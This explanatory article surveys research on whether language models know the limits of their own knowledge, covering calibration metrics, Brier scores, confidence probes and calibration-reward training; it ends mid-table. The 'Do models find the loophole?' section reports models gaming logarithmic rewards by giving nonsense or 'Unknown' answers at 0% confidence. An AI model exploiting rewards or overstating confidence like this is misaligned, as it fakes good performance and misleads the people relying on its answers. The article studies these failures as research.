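# Training language models to know the boundaries of their own knowledge

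## What does it mean for a language model to know what it does not know?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, and choosing among them. This procedure produces both correct answers and fluent false ones, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart from the wording. Research on models' self-knowledge tries to provide another way to tell. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) defines self-knowledge as a model's ability to estimate whether its own answer is likely to be correct. A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot. In the sense researchers use, a model can "know" this boundary without inner awareness, but its confidence must rise and fall with its chance of being right, and it must decline to answer when that chance is too low.

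In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They requested a day and month only if the model knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Self-knowledge could have appeared in three places in this example, and the first is inside the network. Before the model printed a date, it had assigned probabilities to many dates, and its three different answers in three attempts suggest that no date had a high probability. Researchers call this signal *internal confidence*. They read it from the probabilities of tokens (the words and word fragments a model handles) or from activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer answers,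 because a model must divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and every other phrasing of the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used two measures that avoid this problem. For P(True), they showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and read off the probability of "True". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained an added classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly.

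The model could also have said that it was only 2% sure of 3 July. This is *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence, and it is the kind an ordinary user sees. It can differ from the model's internal confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The model could also have declined to give a date, as the request invited it to, which researchers call *abstention*. Abstention requires both a confidence and a threshold below which the model declines to answer. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a pharmacist should set a higher one than a quiz player.

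Whether a fact lies inside a model's knowledge boundary depends partly on how someone phrases the question, since a model may answer correctly in one phrasing and fail in another. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore separates what a model gets right on every phrasing that researchers try from what it would get right on at least one phrasing. In both cases, the survey counts an answer as known when the model gives it a probability above a chosen cutoff, so the boundary also depends on where researchers set that cutoff.

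### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with frequency: of the claims to which a model gives 70%, about 70% are true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this for every value of p, so researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare averages. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

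ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the measure depends on the bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin covers confidence from 80% to 90%. Half its answers have 81% confidence and are right 71% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are right 99% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the bin shows no gap. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, so published ECE values are not always comparable.

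*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to what is true than to what is false. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a multiple-choice test that Steyvers and Peters use as an illustration, the older model GPT-3.5 was overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeded its accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.778 shows that its confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

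A model can have either property without the other, and a user needs both. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads the user to misinterpret a model's confidence, while with zero discrimination the confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cautions that discrimination depends heavily on how well a model performs the underlying task, so when two models are compared, a higher AUROC may reflect better knowledge of the subject rather than better judgment of its own answers. Psychologists have measures that correct for this, but most work on language models reports plain AUROC.

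### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, is a single number that depends on both properties. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* as a way to grade rain forecasts without tempting forecasters to report something other than what they thought. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Brier's original version, which forecasting tournaments often use, adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

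Why this removes the temptation takes two lines to prove. Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the probability the forecaster reports. In the form Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term does not depend on the report, and the second reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p. Raising or lowering the forecast from that point therefore makes the expected score worse.

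A score with this property, whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe, is called a *proper scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper when no other report does equally well. The plain, unsquared distance between forecast and outcome is an intuitive penalty, but it is not proper. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best to exaggerate. Counting how often a forecast falls on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly so, since 51% and 99% get the same score. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is strictly proper like Brier's, but its penalty is infinite when a forecaster is certain and wrong.

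### Ten questions

Consider ten yes/no questions, five of which have the answer yes. Forecaster A gives yes a 50% chance every time. Each forecast has a squared error of 0.25, so A's Brier score, which is the average squared error, is 0.25. Forecaster B gives yes an 80% chance on five questions, and the answer is yes to four of them. B gives yes a 20% chance on the other five, and the answer is yes to one. Eight of B's forecasts have a squared error of 0.04 and two have a squared error of 0.64, so B's Brier score is 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated because each probability they give matches how often the answer is yes, but only B discriminates between questions where yes is more likely and questions where it is less likely.

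The Brier score splits into parts that show the difference. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often such forecasts come true. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate of "yes" (the base rate), and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses plainer names for the first two parts, miscalibration and discrimination.

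The table adds a forecaster C, who sorts the questions as B does but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A and B have the same ECE, and B and C have the same AUROC. The Brier score ranks all three, which is why it recurs in research on forecasting, but it doesn't explain the ranking. Someone who sorted the questions as B does but gave underconfident probabilities of 60% and 40% would score 0.20, the same as the overconfident C. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's own answers, with "is this answer correct?" as the yes/no question.

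Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. If nine statements in ten are true, a forecaster who says 90% every time scores 0.09, much better than B, without distinguishing true statements from false ones. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about weather forecasts, because weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others.

### Unknown facts and open events

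Forecaster A's score of 0.25 reflects a lack of relevant knowledge if the ten questions concern history, but if they concern tosses of a fair coin, 50% was the best possible forecast. Statisticians call uncertainty that more information could remove *epistemic*, and uncertainty that remains because the process is random *aleatoric*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a coin toss as its example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further data or context would improve on a 50% forecast.

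A person's birthday is a fixed fact, so any date a model gives is either right or wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objective probability of such an answer being correct is 0 or 1, and the uncertainty comes entirely from the predictor's limited information or computing power. A model that cannot recall the date can sensibly say "I don't know", because a lookup would settle the question and a guess would almost certainly mislead.

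Nobody can look up the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, such as tomorrow's weather or next year's election. Anyone could truthfully say "I don't know", but that is seldom the best answer because it withholds whatever the speaker does know. Brier illustrated this with ten forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. A forecaster who couldn't tell the days apart should still say 30% each time, and would score 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts did tell the days apart, and scored 0.19.

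Most open events mix the two kinds of uncertainty. A 50% election forecast may come from a careful reading of tied polls or from not having looked at any, and neither the number nor the election's outcome is enough to tell which. Comparing forecasters on many of the same questions can reveal the difference, but this is slow. Aldous simulated contests of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who knew every true probability would still have an average squared error of 0.1675, because the outcomes are random. A contestant whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. Tests of forecasting therefore need far more questions than one might expect to reliably detect a small difference between two models.

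### Training, and three habits of accurate forecasters

Training shapes both a model's answers and its expressions of confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several stages of this training. In *pretraining*, the model acquires broad information by learning to predict a vast amount of text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers reward outputs that people prefer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, they reward correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, as in mathematics or programming. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, this last kind of reward carries no signal about how confident the model should be, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Developers who want calibrated confidence therefore have to train for it separately, which requires deciding what counts as good judgment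 of one's own knowledge.

Training usually targets the confidence a model states and whether it abstains. Studies of forecasting tournaments suggest other targets. In these contests, people or programs give probabilities for future events and are scored once the events resolve. Psychologists found that people who forecast accurately use fine-grained probabilities, revise them often and in small steps, and look for evidence against their own view.

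A calibration test on single answers can miss each of these habits. Suppose that two of the five questions to which B gave 80% were certainties and the other three deserved 67%. A forecaster who saw the difference would expect to score 0.13 on those five questions, against B's 0.16, although both would be calibrated. A test that asks each question only once cannot measure revision. A forecaster who can already tell that next week's estimate will be higher should raise today's, and only a series of forecasts can show a failure to do so. The search for contrary evidence matters because confidence depends on what one has read. A model that searches the web only for supporting evidence may accurately report how strong that one-sided evidence looks.

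The habits also may not carry over to language models. A person who writes 63% instead of 60% has usually thought about the difference, but a model uses the same amount of computation to output either number. It can also write a paragraph of counterarguments on request without changing its forecast.

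## Do models register internally whether they know an answer?

Researchers have several ways to read a model's internal confidence, and they have also tested whether the model acts on it.

### Four ways to read internal confidence

The most direct measure of whether a model knows an answer is the probability it gives to the answer's tokens. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on such questions without extra training, and that calibration improved with size. But when they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. The probabilities were a more reliable guide to which option was best than to whether any option was right.

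P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. With no examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration. Performance also improved when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them, though the gain was smaller for long answers such as computer programs. Hedna (2026) reports in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* that P(True) is consistently better calibrated than stated confidence, and uses P(True) to train the stated confidence of small models.

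Researchers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would get a low score. This method needs no access to the network's internals, but Hedna notes that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Disagreement also doesn't always mean ignorance. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could give a different correct answer every time.

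Finally, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Kadavath and colleagues trained an early, similar classifier called P(IK) in 2022. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Training a linear probe leaves the model unchanged, but they adjusted the whole model along with the classifier, so P(IK) partly measures what a model can learn about itself.

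After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. Discrimination can carry over to a new kind of question even when calibration does not. On arithmetic, P(IK) ranked the questions very well but its probabilities were wrong, with a Brier score of 0.194 that fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic and other tasks.

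These correlations showed that a signal predicts correctness, but not whether the model uses the signal or what exactly it represents. Later researchers studied whether the model uses it by changing activations and watching what the model did.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to concepts people can name. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

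Some features in the model's middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The same features worked for all four types of entity.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could even decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Across the test questions, however, this change reduced refusals only slightly.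 The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

Features that indicate whether the model recognizes a name were found in the base model, before the training that turned it into a chat assistant, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a recognition signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall. Some of the network's attention heads fetch facts about a name, and these heads give less weight to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for names the model knew.

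Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related circuit in which declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. This suppression lets the model answer "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Nothing suppresses the default for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, so the model apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Artificially strengthening the familiarity features during the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport.

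The circuit can produce a wrong answer without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate the features that suppress refusal. Strongly inhibiting those features made the model decline to answer. This account is incomplete, however. The artificial changes had to be large compared with normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Michael Jordan question.

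The Karpathy error shows why familiarity is an imperfect guide to knowledge. A person can recognize a politician's name without knowing the politician's birthday, and a model that declines only when a name is unfamiliar will guess the date. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that distinguished right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.732, on questions the chat model had not declined. But this feature was also active on news text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It may represent the general idea of something being unknown, in which case it would help predict errors but not measure the model's own knowledge.

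### Does confidence control abstention?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use internal confidence to decide whether to abstain. The study gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It excluded Llama 3.1 70B because that model abstained only 4% of the time.

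In the first of four phases, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it by *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 other questions. In a separate request, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

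The second phase repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. That is a small gain for skipping more than half the questions, and it had previously answered many of the skipped ones correctly. Still, its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any single measure of the question's wording and topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and Gemma at about 38%.

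In the third phase, the researchers altered activations only in Gemma, because this requires access to the network. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For half of them, the probability of its answer was far above the probability of abstaining, and for the other half the two were closer. The researchers computed the difference in average activations between the halves and added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of these questions with the strongest push toward low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, and about 28% with no push. As it abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

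This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is less certain that it represents confidence, since the researchers defined it partly by how close the model was to abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turns confidence into a decision. However, their measure of a confidence shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, and Gemma abstains whenever that probability is the highest, so the measure is close to restating the outcome. The second-phase results avoid this problem because the researchers had measured confidence before abstention was an option, but they are correlational.

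In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence mattered about as much as the threshold. But it did not apply the rule literally. When it was 80% confident, it still abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Whether a model acts on its confidence can thus depend on the wording of the instructions.

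The study also found that stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated token probabilities. This comparison gives token probabilities an advantage, because the researchers recalibrated only those. The table gives both measures before and after recalibration.

| Model | Stated ECE: raw | Stated ECE: recalibrated | Token ECE: raw | Token ECE: recalibrated | Stated AUROC | Token AUROC |
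|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Before recalibration, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in every model except GPT-4o, where the two were nearly equal. After recalibration, it was better calibrated in all four models. Token probabilities retain an advantage in discrimination. Recalibrated stated confidence resembles forecaster A in the ten-question example, who was perfectly calibrated but could not tell the questions apart.

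Stated confidence nevertheless helped predict when each model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and question difficulty. This does not show that stated confidence adds any information about which answers are right. The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well, but a probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the token probabilities. In this experiment, at least, the researchers found no hidden, more accurate knowledge of whether the answer was right.

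### Do probes work on new kinds of question?

Other probes predict correctness much better, but often only on questions like those in their training data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, close to chance. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing hallucinations, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The model's activations carried a readable signal on both TruthfulQA and HaluEval, but in almost unrelated directions.

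An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe ranks right answers below wrong ones. In an extreme case from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on a model's early layers separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly, but had an AUROC near 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" added. These probes may have detected whether the words in a sentence belong together, which doesn't indicate truth once the sentence is negated. Probes on the middle layers handled negation well.

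Transfer also varies by model and by direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. On new datasets, probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline, while those on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the baseline on average. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained on a test of whether one sentence follows from another scored an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on the sentence test. Results were better within a single field. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that probes stayed well above chance across different programming tests, though training on the specific test still worked best.

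Training on varied questions helps these methods generalize to new kinds of questions. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that training probes on three datasets instead of one raised AUROC on unseen datasets by 23 to 42 percentage points. Adding three other tasks to P(IK)'s trivia training data raised its AUROC on mathematical word problems from 0.624 to 0.752, even though the training data included no such problems. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on every type of honesty and dishonesty in its tests did well on all of them, while probes trained on single types often failed on others. This shows that one direction can fit many types included in training, which is weaker evidence of generalization than success on an unseen type.

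### Knowledge or difficulty?

A probe that transfers may still be detecting something other than knowledge, such as wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words alone and compared it with well-known probes that separate true statements from false ones. After training on number comparisons, the probes reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, while the word classifier was at chance, with 49%. Wording therefore cannot explain the probes' accuracy. But these probes were tested on statements that people had written, and recognizing a true statement is a different task from predicting whether a model's own answer will be correct.

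Question difficulty is harder to rule out. Kadavath and colleagues noted that P(IK) might have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model could answer it. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and found that P(IK) was somewhat better at predicting a model's own successes than the other model's. A probe that transfers well may still be detecting difficulty, because difficulty transfers too. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) describes a probe that predicted how much a model's answers would vary, and its predictions rose with difficulty across four mathematics tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites evidence that transfer alone does not prove that a probe detects correctness.

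A sharper test uses questions whose difficulty differs between the model and people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with results from both students and models. They trained linear probes on activations from before the model wrote anything. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard students found the problems, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model succeeded. Some of this gap may be noise, since GPT-OSS-20B's success rate was estimated from five attempts per problem, but models with 50 attempts per problem reached only 0.64. Still, the probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did, so they had captured something specific to the model.

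That signal weakened as the model reasoned for longer. On a set of math tests, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so Lugoloobi and colleagues think the information remained but became harder to extract with a linear probe.

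## Can the confidence a model states be trained to match its accuracy?

Most users see only the confidence that a model writes out, which is usually too high unless developers train it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in several wordings, and asked in a separate request for the probability that the answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not remove the gap. On four easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or better.

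The wording could also determine whether a model stated a usable confidence. With one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the questions in a sentiment test. Averaging over all the wordings would hide this failure. The larger models in Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiment were not as far off, though the tests differ.

In an early attempt to train stated confidence, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to give a confidence for each answer, with the model's measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In 2024, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues argued that models must be taught to know what they don't know. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was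 correct.

### What preference tuning and reasoning training do to stated confidence

The chat models in Tian's study had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning. *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, which found that such training had mixed effects on models' capabilities but consistently made them more overconfident. Hu and colleagues undid some of the damage by blending a tuned model's weights with those of the version before tuning. Tian's result may therefore partly reflect how much preference tuning had distorted the token probabilities.

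Reasoning training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. A model that is 20% sure of an answer maximizes its reward by guessing, because a guess gets 0.2 on average and "I don't know" gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked the model for its confidence, the ECE was 0.37, the same as the error rate, which means the model stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model was right 12.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.88.

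A correctness reward does not directly push confidence up, but the model was already overconfident before training, and the reward did nothing to correct it. Yeom and colleagues suggest a further cause of overconfidence in a related method, STaR, which fine-tunes a model only on its own successful solutions. The training data contains no failed solutions labeled as failures, so the model cannot learn from it what failures look like. Their results only partly support this explanation. STaR raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273 in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but slightly lowered it in the 8-billion version.

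Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same networks. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042 on trivia questions, against 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, although their accuracy was almost equal. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two levels.

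Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which parts mattered. Removing the passages in which the model tried alternatives or went back on a step raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only the passage in which it assessed its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory reasoning, and GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. However, forcing a model to think for longer did not reliably help, and R1-Distill-Qwen still rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

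The two findings are compatible if a correctness reward doesn't train confidence but long reasoning gives the model evidence about whether its answer is right. A model that has tried three approaches and reached three different results has a reason to doubt the last one. Damani's correctness-trained model wrote only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which left little room to compare approaches. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B could write up to 8,192 tokens per mathematics problem. Training it for correctness alone raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.64 to 0.78 and cut its ECE from 0.47 to 0.20, though part of the fall in ECE comes from its higher accuracy.

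### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a penalty for misplaced confidence to the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer and sets c to 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward is

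reward = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.64.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
= p² − (q − p)².

The model chooses both the answer and q. For any given answer, the best q is p, as with the plain Brier score. The expected score is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 20%, their expected scores are 0.36 and 0.04. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0, so even a poor guess has a higher expected score than a deliberately wrong answer.

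Without the correctness term, the reward loses this last property. It becomes −(q − c)², whose maximum is zero, and a model can earn that on every question by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this version, the model did that, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Keeping the correctness term is not always enough. Suppose the logarithmic score replaces the squared term, so that a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest 20% guess then has an expected reward of

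0.2 × (1 + ln 0.2) + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30,

while a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns ln 1 = 0. The nonsense answer now wins. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculated that it wins whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The squared penalty does have a limit, so a large enough bonus closes the loophole completely. The bonus in RLCR is just large enough. If the squared term counts double, nonsense wins below a 50% chance.

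### Do models find the loophole?

Damani and colleagues first tested the logarithmic reward on an artificial task, in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. The model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. With the squared term instead, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

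Tan and colleagues found the loophole on ordinary datasets too. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the logarithmic reward cut accuracy from 62.7% to 20.2% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 2.0% on hard ones. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with either the logarithmic reward or the doubled squared term. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On the standard HotpotQA questions, which the model got right about 65% of the time, the logarithmic reward did almost no harm. The damage was worst on the questions the model was least likely to get right, as the calculation predicts.

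A reward without the loophole can still lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues designed several such rewards, including one that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence. The model trained with this reward answered 33.1% of the easier advanced mathematics problems correctly, compared with 53.1% for a model rewarded only for correctness and 51.1% for one trained with RLCR's reward. The proof shows only that the best possible model would not earn more reward by answering badly, and training may stop well short of that model.

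These designs also show that developers can choose which kind of error they prefer. Tan and colleagues ordered their rewards from those that penalize underconfidence more to those that penalize overconfidence more, and the trained models' errors mostly followed that order. The exception was a Qwen3 model that often broke the required answer format, which lowered its accuracy. A medical developer might accept some underconfidence to get fewer confident mistakes.

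### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. So that the model would often have reason to be unsure, they had removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer the question in a third of cases, and both in another third. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present and on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics. The table gives averages for these six under "unseen". The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

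| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
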